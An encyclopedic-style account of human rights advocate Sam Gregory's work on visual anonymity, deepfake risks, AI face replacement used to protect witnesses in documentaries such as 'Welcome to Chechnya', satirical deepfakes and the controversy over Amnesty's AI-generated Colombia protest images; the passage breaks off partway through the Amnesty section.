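# Sam Gregory on protective and creative uses of synthetic media in human rights work

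## From blurred faces to deepfakes: Gregory's work up to 2019

Sam Gregory is a human rights advocate and researcher who spent 25 years at WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video to document abuses. He is best known for warning about deepfakes, realistic AI-made or AI-altered recordings in which people seem to say or do things they never did. He has also argued that AI-made and AI-altered media can serve human rights work, by hiding the faces of people in danger and through satire and advocacy, as long as these uses do not weaken trust in real footage.

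Gregory joined WITNESS in 2000 and directed its programmes through the years described here. He became executive director in early 2023 and left on 28 August 2026, according to WITNESS. He is now a visiting scholar at American University, according to his Tech Policy Press contributor profile, *Sam Gregory*. WITNESS grew out of a 1991 incident in which a Los Angeles resident filmed police officers beating a motorist, Rodney King. The organisation worked first with established campaign groups and later with anyone with a phone and something to show. Gregory calls such people human rights defenders whether or not they do the work for a living.

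### Being seen and staying hidden

Video of an abuse has to be seen to have any effect, but the police can watch it too. In his doctoral thesis, *From Social Media to Deepfakes* (2024), Gregory treats this conflict between visibility and obscurity as one of the constants of his research.

The case he returned to most often came from Syria. Rafeeq, an activist in Homs, said that government teams studied the protest videos activists uploaded, and that security forces later arrested his friends at checkpoints for protesting. One detainee denied under torture that he had ever joined a rally, and the interrogator then played him footage that showed his face. Another man was detained over a clip of him clearing rubble from a street. Gregory quoted this account at length in WITNESS's *Visual Anonymity and YouTube’s New Blurring Tool* (2012). He had given older examples in WITNESS's *Human rights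 video, privacy and visual anonymity in the Facebook age* (2011). Burmese intelligence agents searched citizens' footage of the 2007 protests for faces, and in 2009 the Iranian government took pictures of protesters from YouTube and asked the public to name them.

Gregory (2015), in *Technology and citizen witnessing*, described the choice facing a witness who has filmed a violation on her phone. She can upload the footage at once to a big platform, which may bring attention in time to matter, but then she ought to blur faces and remove identifying data. She can instead keep it for investigators, but then she must leave the faces and data intact because a court will need them. Very often she wants to do both, and consumer tools suit neither purpose. Uploading is also risky and doesn't guarantee an audience. By 2015 the Syrian war had produced more than half a million videos and images of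 violations, and a clip could go unnoticed among them while still being easy for the police to find.

Gregory's answer was "visual anonymity", a person's ability to appear in images or video without being identifiable. He developed the idea in "Human Rights Made Visible", a 2012 book chapter that, according to his thesis, grounds it in human rights norms and the ethics of recording other people's suffering. In blog posts from the same period, he set out the legal reasoning. Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information through any media, and Article 12 protects people from arbitrary interference with their privacy. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights contains matching guarantees, and it allows limits on expression only where the law provides for them and they are necessary for purposes such as national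 security or the rights of others. Gregory argued that people need to be able to communicate anonymously to exercise either right actively. He conceded that the right to anonymity cannot be absolute, because criminals use it too. He asked that the option exist and that no general rule forbid it in advance.

None of the articles he cited mentions anonymity, so his argument rests on an inference. The inference is reasonable, since two successive UN special rapporteurs on freedom of expression, Frank La Rue and David Kaye, had also tied anonymity to free speech, as Gregory noted in WITNESS's *Why YouTube's Blurring Tool Matters* (2016). Gregory himself extended this link from text to images. Privacy campaigners in 2011 mostly worried about data. Software such as Tor could conceal the internet address from which someone sent a video, but that was little help if the sender's face was in it. By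 then, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had used consumer facial recognition software and public Facebook photos to identify about a third of the people they tested in a public place.

Many of the people WITNESS worked with chose to show their faces when they spoke, and Gregory defended that choice provided they gave informed consent, meaning they understood how others might use their image and what the consequences could be. Visual anonymity was for people who wanted to be heard but could not safely be recognised, and for bystanders who had never agreed to appear.

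### ObscuraCam, YouTube and the cost of a blur

WITNESS turned the idea into software with the Guardian Project, a group of open-source developers. They released ObscuraCam for Android phones in June 2011, and *Announcing ObscuraCam v1* (Derek, 2011) explained how it worked. When the user took a photo or opened an old one, the app removed hidden data such as GPS position, time and camera model, then scanned for faces and pixelated them by default. The user could add areas the scan had missed, black out a face, or pixelate everything except one chosen person. The user could also put Groucho Marx glasses on somebody, partly as a joke and partly as a quick way to defeat facial recognition. The first release handled only still images. Version 2, which WITNESS (2012) publicised that March, anonymised faces in video.

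An app for activists would not reach most of the people who happen to film something terrible, so WITNESS also used ObscuraCam as a reference design, a working example to show large companies that this could be done. Gregory told RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster, in early 2012 that he wanted developers to ask themselves, "Could I build this functionality into my mass-market products?"

WITNESS had approached YouTube about visual anonymity in 2011. On 18 July 2012 YouTube launched a tool that blurred every face in a video with one click and then offered to delete the original. Conway, who worked on policy at YouTube, announced it in *Face blurring* and quoted the complaint in WITNESS's 2011 report *Cameras Everywhere* that no video site or hardware maker offered such a tool. The announcement did not mention ObscuraCam. WITNESS's influence on YouTube is therefore well documented, but the evidence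 that ObscuraCam contributed to it comes only from Gregory and his colleagues.

Conway warned that the tool could leave some faces or frames unblurred because of poor light, an awkward angle or an obstruction, and an investigator may need only one clear frame. In February 2016 YouTube added a version that let users pick which faces or objects to blur. Gregory welcomed it and called on Facebook, Twitter and Snapchat to follow.

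Blurring a face protects a witness by removing information, some of which viewers need. They cannot see the witness's fear, grief or hesitation, or judge for themselves whether the person seems truthful, and they soon find it hard to tell a series of blurred speakers apart. Gregory's writing in these years dwelt more on the loss of evidence. WITNESS and the Guardian Project tried to address that loss with ObscuraCam's companion, InformaCam, which kept an intact, encrypted copy for a trusted recipient and made a redacted copy for the public. This was a sensible solution for a future trial, but ordinary viewers still saw only the blurred version.

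Abusers could use the same tools. RFE/RL pointed out that men who film their own assaults, such as skinheads attacking minorities, might escape the police by blurring themselves. Gregory conceded that anonymity is not absolute, which addresses the problem in principle, but an app cannot distinguish a victim from an attacker.

### Synthetic media and "Prepare, Don't Panic"

By 2018 Gregory was paying attention to a different kind of alteration, synthetic media, which is images, video or audio that someone has generated or altered with AI. A deepfake is synthetic media that realistically shows a person saying or doing something they did not, or that gives them another person's face or voice. The word had a narrower everyday meaning at first. In the post that opened its work on the subject, WITNESS (2018) explained that people used "deepfake" for the output of face-swapping software, with which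 early users had made pornography of people without their consent.

Those early deepfakes relied on the generative adversarial network, a pair of AI systems trained against each other. One produces images and the other learns to distinguish them from real ones, so each improvement in the second forces an improvement in the first. Besides swapping faces, AI tools could transfer one person's expressions onto another's face, fit lip movements to an existing soundtrack, imitate a voice, or remove an object from a scene. Gregory distinguishes these techniques from what he calls shallowfakes, which people make without AI by slowing a clip down, cutting it misleadingly, or claiming that it comes from another place or year.

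WITNESS called its programme "Prepare, Don't Panic". It began on 11 June 2018 with a meeting between WITNESS and First Draft, a project on misinformation then based at Harvard. Thirty technologists, machine learning specialists, human rights researchers and journalists attended, under a rule that nobody would attribute remarks to individuals. WITNESS published the results that July as *Mal-uses of AI-generated Synthetic Media and Deepfakes* (2018) and named Gregory as the contact for next steps.

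One fear was that someone could edit a detail into or out of real footage and ruin its value as evidence. A convincing double of a real person could incite violence. Forgers could imitate news reports to outpace fact-checkers, or produce more false material than anyone could check. An official caught on camera could also claim that the recording was a deepfake. This last danger, which researchers call the liar's dividend, can arise without any deepfake being made, as long as the public has heard of them.

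WITNESS and the other participants proposed research on tracking a video's origin and edits without exposing vulnerable creators. They also wanted threat models for particular groups, better tools for finding earlier copies of a video, and more participants from outside the United States and Europe. The concern for vulnerable creators came directly from the earlier work on blurring. Data that proves a video is real can also lead the police to whoever shot it, and Gregory later brought that concern to C2PA, the coalition that writes a technical standard for such data.

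WITNESS spent two sentences of its opening post on the benefits of synthetic media. It listed telepresence, virtual reality, animation and dubbing as positive applications, along with future uses in autonomous systems. It put face-swapping among the tools open to misuse and did not suggest that a swapped face might shield a witness, although it had been asking companies for better ways to hide faces for seven years.

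The last of the programme's twelve recommendations, on WITNESS's *Prepare, Don't Panic* page, calls for ethical standards on the use of synthetic media in political and civil society campaigning, which implies that some such use is legitimate. But WITNESS kept adding to the page until at least 2021, so the list is weak evidence of what Gregory thought in 2018.

### What Gregory said about beneficial uses

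Gregory's most direct early answer on the subject is in *In-Depth Interview*, which the German broadcaster DW published without a date. Its contents place it in late 2020. Gregory mentioned that WITNESS had been running Deepfakery, a series of online talks that began on 27 August 2020, and his example of a miscaptioned clip was a video "from 2010 and not from 2020". The interview therefore came after the documentary "Welcome to Chechnya" had used AI to disguise the people in it, and it does not show what his views were in 2018 or 2019.

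When DW asked whether synthetic media could also be an opportunity, Gregory said that he came from a creative background, that WITNESS existed to make filming and editing accessible to more people, and that companies were already exploring ways to make video more cheaply. He also called satire a positive use. But he expected malicious uses to outweigh the good ones unless people found structured ways to respond to them, and he thought too many in the field were assuming that things would sort themselves out. He wanted to know whether developers were adding watermarks, keeping a record that led back to the original, and thinking about consent from the start.

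He added, "I think 99% of the usage of these are malicious." The figure reads as an impression rather than a measurement, and he had just said that he enjoyed playing with such apps himself. He accepted that good uses existed but thought their value depended on what people did about the bad ones.

In 2019 Gregory talked almost entirely about the harmful uses of synthetic media. He was by then co-chairing a working group on the social effects of AI at the Partnership on AI, which brings companies and civil society together. That June, WITNESS held a meeting on AI-made misinformation with the Partnership and the BBC (WITNESS, 2019). In *Preparing for deepfakes against journalism* (2019), a case study for the European Broadcasting Union, he warned journalists against moving "too fast to a 'you-can't-believe-anything-approach'". He argued that this approach would fundamentally damage trust in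 journalism and in communication, and that nothing yet justified it.

On 1 November 2019, Gregory spoke at a Philadelphia gallery with Ivan Sigal of Global Voices, a network of citizen journalists. The edited conversation appeared as Sigal (2019), in *Weapons of Perception*. Gregory said that faking video had been possible for twenty years, but now more people could do it, the edits were less visible, and audiences were already inclined to distrust what they saw. He thought famous politicians were fairly well protected, but female journalists and activists were not, since they already faced sexual and reputational attacks and had no institution behind them. He held the same position on visibility and anonymity as he had since 2011, but with less optimism. An activist may badly want attention one day and need to disappear the next, and phones that track their owners make that hard. He and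 Sigal did not discuss beneficial uses of deepfakes.

A month later, on 4 December, the European Science-Media Hub's *A scientist's opinion* published an interview with Gregory. He said that most deepfakes were still sexual images made without consent. The other clear trend was people dismissing real recordings as fake, which he expected to cause at least as much trouble as the fakes themselves. Groups in Brazil's favelas had told WITNESS that the police would dismiss any video the groups shot as fake. Gregory also distrusted broad legal bans. He thought a new Californian law on deceptive election content might become a model, but feared that similar laws elsewhere would let governments treat legitimate advocacy, or an openly partisan edit, as deception.

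At the end of 2019, Gregory wanted preparation for deepfakes without panic, and rules narrow enough not to restrict political speech. He had argued for most of a decade that people at risk should be able to testify without being recognised, but he didn't propose AI as a way to do this in either of these last two conversations.

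## Face replacement in "Welcome to Chechnya" and later documentaries

David France's documentary "Welcome to Chechnya" aired on HBO on 30 June 2020. It follows Russian activists who smuggle gay men and lesbians out of Chechnya, a Russian republic whose government had been imprisoning and torturing gay people since 2017 and pressing their families to kill them. France disguised the people fleeing with face replacement, which puts another face over a filmed person's face while keeping their expressions and movements. The film gave Gregory a finished example of an AI disguise that hid a witness's identity but still showed their emotions.

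### Why France needed faces

Some of the people France filmed were in danger from their own relatives. Thomson, in *Digital Disguise*, described a young woman, renamed Anya, whose father was a Chechen official. Her uncle demanded sex and threatened to tell her father that she was a lesbian if she refused. She expected her father to kill her if he found out. France promised everyone he filmed a disguise that would fool their own mothers, but told them he did not yet know how to make one. He said in VFX Voice's *Unveiling the Truth About the LGBTQ Purge in Welcome to Chechnya* (2021) that they gave him permission on condition that they could approve the result.

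France could have filmed his subjects in shadow, but he had watched television interviews with survivors who sat in the dark with altered voices. He never doubted their stories, but he found it hard to connect with them, he recalled in *Deepfake Technology Enters the Documentary World*, a New York Times article archived by News Sniffer.

France originally planned to trace over the footage and turn people into cartoon figures. The drawings left people recognizable because they exaggerated noses, foreheads and ears, the features a mother would know. Snapchat-style glasses and masks either hid too little or made the film look frivolous. France told Screen Daily that without a solution he would have had to abandon the release and destroy everything.

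### How the new faces were made

France turned to Ryan Laney, a visual effects supervisor who had worked on Harry Potter and Spider-Man films, and to Laney's colleague Johnny Han. They started from style transfer, a technique that separates a picture's content from its style, so that software can repaint a photograph to look like a Van Gogh. Laney's version gave the witness a volunteer's facial features while keeping the witness's own expression.

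Thalia Wheatley, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, tested several versions on viewers before France settled on one. Thomson put the number of viewers at 109 students, while France remembered about 200. A cartoon version did worst. A version that left the witness's own eyes showing also did badly, and Wheatley suspected that the brain could not reconcile one person's eyes with another's face. The winning version replaced the eyes as well, and France said it scored slightly higher for empathy than an uncovered face. Laney, however, recalled in befores & afters' *How ‘Welcome to Chechnya’ used A.I. and machine learning techniques to mask* (2021) that viewers worried more about an uncovered person, who seemed to be at risk, but found the disguised one slightly less unsettling. By both accounts, the test measured viewers' feelings and did not check whether a cousin, for example, would recognise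 a disguised witness.

The volunteers were mostly queer activists in New York, many of whom France found through Instagram. They needed only a loose resemblance to the witnesses. Laney looked for similar cheeks, temples and hairlines, because software can reshape a chin far more easily than it can slim a face. Nine cameras filmed each volunteer seated before a blue screen in a Brooklyn studio. France had already finished editing, so the crew could copy the light in each scene. For Anya, they copied the light of a fluorescent Burger King, a car in daylight and a dark aeroplane. VFX Voice reported 122 lighting set-ups. The volunteers turned and tilted their heads, blinked, and spoke a sentence containing every mouth shape used in Russian.

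fxguide's *Lessons learnt for machine learning VFX* gives the most detailed account of what came next. Software found the witness's face in every frame and centred it. It then reduced the angle and expression of that face to a list of numbers and searched the volunteer's footage for the frames with the closest numbers, matching colour and lighting too. From these two sets of pictures a neural network learned how the two faces correspond, for example which shape of the volunteer's mouth goes with a given shape of the witness's. It could then draw the volunteer's face making the witness's expression. Laney often trained separate versions for a single scene or even a single shot. For extreme close-ups he trained a second network on the same volunteer's face to add detail.

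Artists then fitted the new face into the picture and checked every frame. According to Kaufman, Laney restricted the artists on *Welcome to Chechnya* to technical corrections, so they could not improve a performance. Much of the labour went into problems that in principle had nothing to do with AI. The crew had shot on phones and small tourist cameras, and halfway through the work France saw faces drift off people's heads and sometimes land on a plant. The software redrew cigarette smoke in the colours of human skin, so the artists removed the smoke, replaced the face and put the smoke back.

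Laney accidentally found some evidence that the expressions came from the witnesses. Because of casting problems, he disguised the same child twice, using two different women whom he had made to look younger. The faces were different, but the expressions seemed exactly the same to him. This was his own judgement of a single case, though the comparison tests the central claim quite directly.

Volunteers from New York's Russian-speaking community re-recorded the witnesses' lines because electronic alteration made people sound like machines. When a witness hesitates, the viewer therefore sees the witness's own expression but hears a volunteer's voice.

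For security, the crew moved footage onto encrypted drives and overwrote the camera cards so that nobody could recover it from them. The editors used computers that had never been on the internet, and a courier brought Laney the originals. When the disguises were ready, France showed them to the witnesses, who spotted dangers he had missed. One jacket had been a gift, a piece of jewellery was a family heirloom, and the shape of one man's head made him recognisable. The artists changed all of these, altered rooms, and often replaced the view through the window with one from a different country. Laney told Kaufman that one man found that watching himself with another face helped him come to terms with what had happened.

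Sources differ slightly on how many people were disguised. Thomson gives 22, and Coyle, of the Associated Press, counted 22 volunteers. Laney, VFX Voice, fxguide and Screen Daily give 23. Laney's figure deserves more weight because his team went through the film and listed every face to cover. According to fxguide, the work covered 480 shots.

### The halo and Lapunov's real face

Laney said that the faces came out sharper than he expected, and that his team then softened them so that nobody would think the filmmakers were trying to fool the audience. This left a blurred border around the altered face, which he and France called a halo. fxguide explains that the artists blurred the original face before laying the new one on top, which fits the effect's other name, "underblur".

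*From Principles to Practices* (Leibowicz and Cardona, 2024), a report for the Partnership on AI, describes the altered subjects as having "overhead halos". This seems to be a misunderstanding. France, Laney and the journalists who interviewed them all place the blur around the face, and nobody who made the film mentions anything overhead.

The film opens with a card saying that people fleeing for their lives "have been digitally disguised". The team exaggerated the blur in roughly the first 20 shots and cut some of their dialogue so that viewers would look at the faces instead of reading subtitles. The Russian activists mostly appear undisguised, so the blur also shows who is in the most danger. Laney told MadeGood that he wanted the effect to signal that someone needs protection, as the familiar blurred oval does in witness interviews.

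Late in the film, a refugee called Grisha speaks at a press conference. A woman hands him a microphone and calls him Maxim Lapunov, and the borrowed face dissolves into his own as brown eyes turn blue. Lapunov had gone public before the effects work began, so France had no need to hide him. France disguised him until that point so that the audience would understand how much Lapunov risked by giving his name. France was open about this dramatic purpose, which differs from the justification for disguising Anya.

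### Gregory's view of the film

Gregory commented on the film the week it was released, when Heilweil interviewed him for *How deepfakes could actually do some good* (2020). He said that activists he had spoken to considered this kind of face replacement one of the few compelling uses of the technology. He thought it could keep human features and emotion visible and "preserve the essential humanity of people who faced horrible abuses". He also mentioned women who had described sexual assaults on video from behind Snapchat masks. He said it had seemed one of the most positive potential uses "over the last couple of years", which would date his interest to about 2018. That interest does not appear in his 2019 interviews, so the date rests on his recollection.

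He also wondered how closely a face double should match the race, gender and age of the person being disguised, and warned that people could use the same technology to misrepresent and target activists.

Gregory singled out the film's preservation of emotion, which blurring had destroyed. Later that year, he told DW that he looked to developers for watermarks, a record leading back to the original, and attention to consent from the start. The film also fits these criteria. The witnesses approved their disguises, the volunteers knew whom they were shielding, and the halo acts as a watermark that anyone can see. However, a public record linking the disguised image to the original would expose the witness, so the film could meet that request only in private.

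France and Laney rejected the word "deepfake". France told befores & afters, "I think deepfake is the crime, not the technique," and Laney argued that deepfakes are by nature made without consent. Gregory used the word more broadly and was content to call the film's face replacement a good deepfake. His usage is more practical, since a law or platform rule against deepfakes might apply to the film whatever its makers call it.

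WITNESS gave the film a long session in its online series *Deepfakery* in September 2020. The programme lists Kat Cizek of MIT, not Gregory, as France's interviewer. Immerse's *A summary of key insights from Deepfakery* later called France's approach a potential model of ethical use. That endorsement came from the series, and Gregory's own recorded praise is narrower.

### The BBC and Alcoholics Anonymous

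Laney later offered the technique as a service, and Jennifer Ngo used it in "Faceless", her film about the Hong Kong democracy protests. The best-documented successor is "I'm an Alcoholic: Inside Recovery", which the BBC broadcast on 7 December 2022. It is about Alcoholics Anonymous, whose members by tradition do not reveal themselves outside meetings. The producers interviewed three members, according to the trade magazine Broadcast.

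The BBC gave its own account in Partnership on AI's *How the BBC used face swapping to anonymize interviewees* (2024). The interviewees agreed to the disguise before filming began. A narrator told viewers at the start that "deepfake technology" had changed the faces, and a caption repeated this whenever an interviewee appeared. These notices are easier to understand than a halo, whose meaning viewers have to learn. The producers wanted to avoid blurring the faces of the interviewees, who were recovering alcoholics, because blurring can make people look like suspects.

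The practical demands were smaller than those on "Welcome to Chechnya" but still considerable. The crew had to film all the key interviews on the same day to keep the lighting identical, and earlier than usual to leave time for the effects. One man's beard made his disguise harder. Face replacement also added to the budget, though telling the audience about it was free.

The BBC called the result a success, though it had not studied what viewers thought of the faces or whether they understood the captions. It acknowledged that an attractive new face might win an interviewee undeserved sympathy, and that if disguise becomes easy, producers might grant anonymity to people they should press harder to speak openly.

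The BBC has since built its own tool. The BBC's *Safer, smarter storytelling with AI* (2025) describes replacing a contributor's face with that of a consenting actor, and shows an interview from its "Disclosure" series with a caption about the AI disguise. The BBC's *AI Transparency* guidance requires a direct notice to the audience in such cases. CBC, the Canadian public broadcaster, considered an AI disguise for a news source but decided against it. Leibowicz and Cardona report that CBC was unhappy with how little responsibility the software provider had taken, and thought its audience was not yet familiar enough with synthetic media.

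### What viewers notice

Wöhler, Ikehata and Aizawa (2024), in *Investigating the Perception of Facial Anonymization Techniques in 360° Videos*, compared face-swapping with the older methods. They recorded 16 half-minute scenes in streets, parks and other public places, then made four versions of each, with the faces untouched, covered by black boxes, blurred or swapped. Twenty Americans watched on ordinary screens, and 20 people at a university in Japan wore headsets. Each person saw every scene once, without sound, with four scenes in each version. After each clip, they said whether they thought it was anonymised and, if so, how.

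| Version shown | Correct answers, screen | Correct answers, headset |
|---|---|---|
| Black boxes | 91.25% | 96.25% |
| Blurring | 86.25% | 85.0% |
| Face-swapping | 32.5% | 42.5% |
| Untouched | 58.7% | 87.5% |

Viewers mostly did not notice the face swaps, even though the researchers had given every passer-by the same artificial face. People on ordinary screens who did notice found swapping less distracting than the other methods and less harmful to realism. Both groups also rated it less effective at hiding people.

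That last rating measures only how protected people looked, because nobody in the study tried to identify a person they knew. A black box looks safe because viewers can see that it hides something. Wöhler and colleagues cite better evidence of real protection, an earlier experiment in which viewers tried to name public figures behind swapped faces and mostly could not. Their own clips also showed strangers walking past, which is very different from a woman describing why her father might kill her.

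The low recognition rate is the most important finding for Gregory's argument. These viewers missed most of the swapped faces even though they knew some clips contained them and had seen an example. An audience with no warning would probably do worse, so the halo and the BBC's captions are essential to any claim that such a film is honest with its viewers.

### Where the disguise can fail

Replacing someone's face leaves other identifying details in view. France's team also had to deal with voices, clothes, rooms and one man's skull, and they found some of these problems only because the witnesses checked the footage. A person's story can also identify them. Anya's relatives know whether an uncle made that threat, so they could recognize her from her account even with a different face. The UK Data Service's *Anonymisation for image, audio and video data*, written for researchers who share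 recordings, warns that technical changes may not reduce the risk enough when individuals are identifiable.

The BBC's editorial guidelines prefer blurring to pixelation because people can sometimes reverse pixelation. Face replacement is different because most of what the viewer sees comes from another person. But Laney aimed to keep "100 percent of the motion", so a close relative may still recognize someone by the way they smile. France and Laney have described the witnesses' reviews and the Dartmouth test, but no attempt by an outsider to unmask anyone. Stealing the original footage would be easier than reversing the mask, so the encrypted drives mattered as much as the neural network. The BBC gives a similar reason for doing the work in-house, since it would not have to share an interviewee's likeness with another company.

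Newer face-replacement software can leave too much of the original person's identity in the output, even when it scores well in training. In *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams*, Luo, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied systems that keep the whole original video as a guide, which preserves expression well but also feeds the old identity into the process. When they swapped faces of varying likeness into 64 videos, likeness varied by more than 0.75 on their scale, but the usual training error moved by less than 0.05 on average. Their remedy adds a penalty equal to one minus the similarity between the output and the new face, as measured by face-recognition software. That suits film and live streaming, but protecting a witness also requires checking how much the output still resembles the witness.

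Gregory's question about race remains open. In 2024 the BBC asked whether it would be appropriate to change someone's race in a face swap, but did not answer. A different apparent ethnicity might hide a person better, but in a film about persecution it could mislead viewers about whom the persecutors target.

The volunteers are also at risk, because their real faces appear on people whom a violent government wants to find. Most of France's volunteers lived in New York, far from Chechnya, and had agreed to act as what he called a human shield. A volunteer living in the same country as the witness would be in far more danger. France used his own face in footage of a rape that the attackers had filmed, because he would not ask any of the volunteers to appear in it. An invented face avoids this risk to volunteers, but when Laney made the film, he could not keep one steady as it moved. The 2024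 study used an invented face successfully, although it broke down in profile or when something covered much of it. The BBC pointed out that even a generated face might resemble a real person by chance.

The time and equipment needed for face replacement have changed the most. France's disguises added nearly a year to the production, according to MIT Open Documentary Lab's *David France* (2020). In 2026 Luo and colleagues swapped faces at 20 frames a second on a single consumer graphics card, in videos of up to ten minutes, using one picture of the new face instead of a nine-camera shoot. An activist group could now afford face replacement that once needed a Hollywood effects team, but it would still have to replace the voices, secure the original footage and check the frame with each witness for identifying details such as an heirloom.

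## Satire, AI imagery and the Amnesty dispute, 2021-2023

Face replacement alters footage of real events. Satirists and campaigners also use synthetic media to show events that never happened. Gregory wants satirical deepfakes protected, but in May 2023 he publicly objected when Amnesty International published labelled AI images that it said it had made to protect protesters.

### "Just Joking!"

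In December 2021 WITNESS and the Co-Creation Studio at MIT's Open Documentary Lab published "Just Joking!", a report on deepfakes and satire. Gregory produced it with Katerina Cizek of MIT. Henry Ajder, who led the research, wrote it with Joshua Glick. They examined more than 70 recent cases. According to WITNESS's *Deepfakes and Satire Report Released*, some were powerful satire, art or activism, such as videos that mocked authoritarian leaders. In others, people used comedy to glorify the powerful or attack marginalised communities and then, once the video had spread and caused harm, said they were only joking.

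The report excerpt *Deepfake Tools of the Trade* (Ajder and Glick, 2021) describes two art projects that show powerful people saying things they never said. In "Spectre", by Bill Posters and Daniel Howe, deepfakes of Mark Zuckerberg, Kim Kardashian and others boast about harvesting people's data to manipulate them. In Stephanie Lepp's "Deep Reckonings", the US Supreme Court justice Brett Kavanaugh and the broadcaster Alex Jones appear to face up to what they have said and done. Posters and Lepp disagreed about disclosure, which means telling the audience, in a form they will notice, that AI made or altered what they see. Lepp added watermarks, and disclaimers at the start and end, because she believed people could be moved by a video they knew was fake. Posters left out any introductory text because he thought it would weaken the work.

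Ajder and Glick did not take a side. They wrote that an explicit label might neutralise the satire, while a subtle one, or none, might lead viewers or moderators to misread it. Lepp's approach seems safer for anything that will circulate online, where people cut and repost clips. This often leads to context collapse, when content reaches people without the context that made its meaning clear. In early 2021 the effects artist Chris Ume and the impersonator Miles Fisher posted deepfakes of Tom Cruise playing golf and doing a magic trick. The account name, DeepTomCruise, was a fairly clear sign that the videos were fake, but some people who came across them elsewhere thought they were real. A disclaimer at the start of a video would have been no more likely to survive reposting than the account name, but a watermark across the picture might have survived.

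People also try to get satirists' work removed. The rapper Jay-Z made a copyright complaint to YouTube about deepfakes of his voice reciting Shakespeare and singing Billy Joel. Google rejected the complaint, but Ajder and Glick worried that similar ones could succeed against political work, because YouTube's automated copyright system is poor at recognising fair use and few creators can afford to go to court.

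*¡Es broma! Deepfakes, sátira y las políticas de los medios artificiales* (2021), MIT Open Documentary Lab and WITNESS's Spanish summary of "Just Joking!", asks whether any practical steps could help people tell satire from abuse. It also asks whether satirists ever need consent from someone in power, and whether platforms should treat a crude deepfake that fools a few viewers like one designed to deceive. "Just Joking!" provides no test for separating satire from abuse, but its account of the "just joking" excuse suggests a rough rule. Satirists usually want the audience to get the joke, so a claim of humour first made after the damage is done deserves suspicion.

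The Brazilian journalist Bruno Sartori made a video that easily passes this test. He put President Jair Bolsonaro's face on an orange, according to Global Voices' *A Brazilian journalist uses deepfake to make political satire* (2019). Nobody would mistake the orange for the president, but a foreigner might miss the point. "Orange" is Brazilian slang connected with corruption schemes, and the president's son Flávio had been under investigation over alleged money laundering.

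Other campaigners have made serious use of deepfakes of the dead. In October 2020, a Mexican campaign recreated the murdered journalist Javier Valdez to demand justice from the government. Wallach, who worked on it, recalled in D&AD's *How one advertising agency spoke truth with a deepfake* that the group Propuesta Cívica told him the video had got stalled parts of the case moving. He was describing the success of his own campaign, and other pressure may have contributed.

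### What Gregory wanted for satire

When "Just Joking!" came out, Gregory called for a serious conversation about "protecting the creative, political power of deepfakes satire". He said WITNESS had learned from three years of research how people use claims of humour to disguise "gaslighting and malice", and he demanded consistent policies from platforms and from the companies that make deepfake apps. In his thesis, Gregory predicted that remix and satire would be among the hardest material for platforms to handle. A platform could not remove every deepfake of a politician without also removing satire such as Sartori's orange, and exempting everything labelled satire would give abusers the excuse they want.

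Gregory has not proposed a formula for these cases. WITNESS (2023) asked in its June guidance that rules on satire follow international standards for freedom of expression, which protects satirists but leaves much to moderators' judgement. Gregory wants moderators to use that judgement. When Meta decided to end fact-checking on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, he acknowledged in WITNESS's *Meta* that moderation sometimes goes wrong, but said that it more often prevents harm and hate. His colleague Vazquez Llorente was more enthusiastic about satire in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, writing that satirical deepfakes could interest people who otherwise ignore politics and that such uses should be celebrated as well as protected.

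This tolerance is compatible with Gregory's earlier comment to DW that he thought 99% of uses were malicious, because he was talking about deepfakes in general, most of which were sexual images made without consent. Tech Policy Press' *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* looked only at political ones and found that most were not meant to mislead. Some were absurd jokes, while others promoted causes or tried to make candidates look good. A policy that presumes malice would therefore be wrong about most political deepfakes.

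Gregory became more worried about humour after OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator with its own social app, in September 2025. In *Straight to Video*, an interview on the podcast Computer Says Maybe, he complained that the app made faking events and taking other people's likenesses seem like normal fun. Users could easily crop out its visible watermark, and the provenance data, a machine-readable record of how a file was made, rarely reached viewers on other platforms. He still considered satire and allegory legitimate uses of AI video, but wanted people to know what was synthetic so they could decide for themselves whether it was funny or deceptive.

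anlen and Cizek, in *How AI Ate Satire*, were gloomier. Satire works, they argued, because people know what is real and can therefore laugh at what isn't, and realistic AI video is wearing away that shared knowledge. In March 2025 someone in a Pikachu costume really did run past riot police at a protest in Turkey. AI versions followed at once, with Pikachu waving a protest flag or flanked by Batman and the Joker. People identified the fakes quickly, which suggests that audiences were coping better than the column's title implies.

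### Amnesty's pictures of Colombia

On 28 April 2021, tens of thousands of Colombians began protesting against a proposed tax increase, corruption and police brutality. The protests lasted for months, and dozens of people died. Amnesty's Norwegian branch marked the second anniversary on Twitter with AI-generated pictures. One showed police dragging away a woman draped in a flag. Another showed a woman in front of flames, with text stating that police had raped and insulted women and LGBTI people at the protests. A small note in the bottom left corner read "Illustrations produced by artificial intelligence". The pictures also appeared on an Amnesty Instagram account with more than a million followers, according to Irish Legal News' *Amnesty criticised over use of AI-generated images*.

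The pictures depicted real events but contained many mistakes. VICE's *Amnesty Uses Warped, AI-Generated Images to Portray Police Brutality in Colombia* (2023) noted that the stripes on the Colombian flag were in the wrong order. Faces and hands were distorted, the officers' names were gibberish, and one policeman's helmet made no sense. Pontone's *Amnesty International Slammed Over AI Protest Images* (2023) added that the police uniforms were out of date.

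Amnesty told Gizmodo that it had wanted to depict the abuses without exposing anyone who was there to reprisals. Many protesters had covered their faces for fear of the security forces, and the Colombian authorities were prosecuting some of those who had not. Amnesty also said that it needed a substitute for photographs because many of the abuses had happened in the dark, after security forces cut the electricity. It had consulted partner organisations in Colombia before choosing AI.

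In a longer statement to VICE, Amnesty described the pictures as symbolic artwork about the fear that still kept victims from speaking publicly. It said it had labelled them to avoid misleading anyone, and had used vivid colours and left in imperfections to distinguish them from photographs. This last explanation is hard to accept for the flag. Although viewers may recognise a machine-made picture from a strange hand, Colombians would take the wrong flag as a sign that nobody had checked the picture. Visible errors are also a poor long-term form of disclosure, since image generators keep getting better at avoiding them.

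Photographers and artists were among the critics. In remarks to the Guardian that Pedestrian.TV repeated, Juancho Torres, a photojournalist in Bogotá, asked what credibility an organisation would have once it published AI images. He said reporters had risked their lives to photograph the strike and a friend of his had lost an eye. The artist Molly Crabapple thought the pictures would encourage people who deny atrocities to call Amnesty a liar, and told the organisation to use photojournalism or actual illustrations. Roland Meyer, a media scholar, objected that image generators reproduce visual stereotypes almost by default, so they turn real events into clichés even when used for a good cause.

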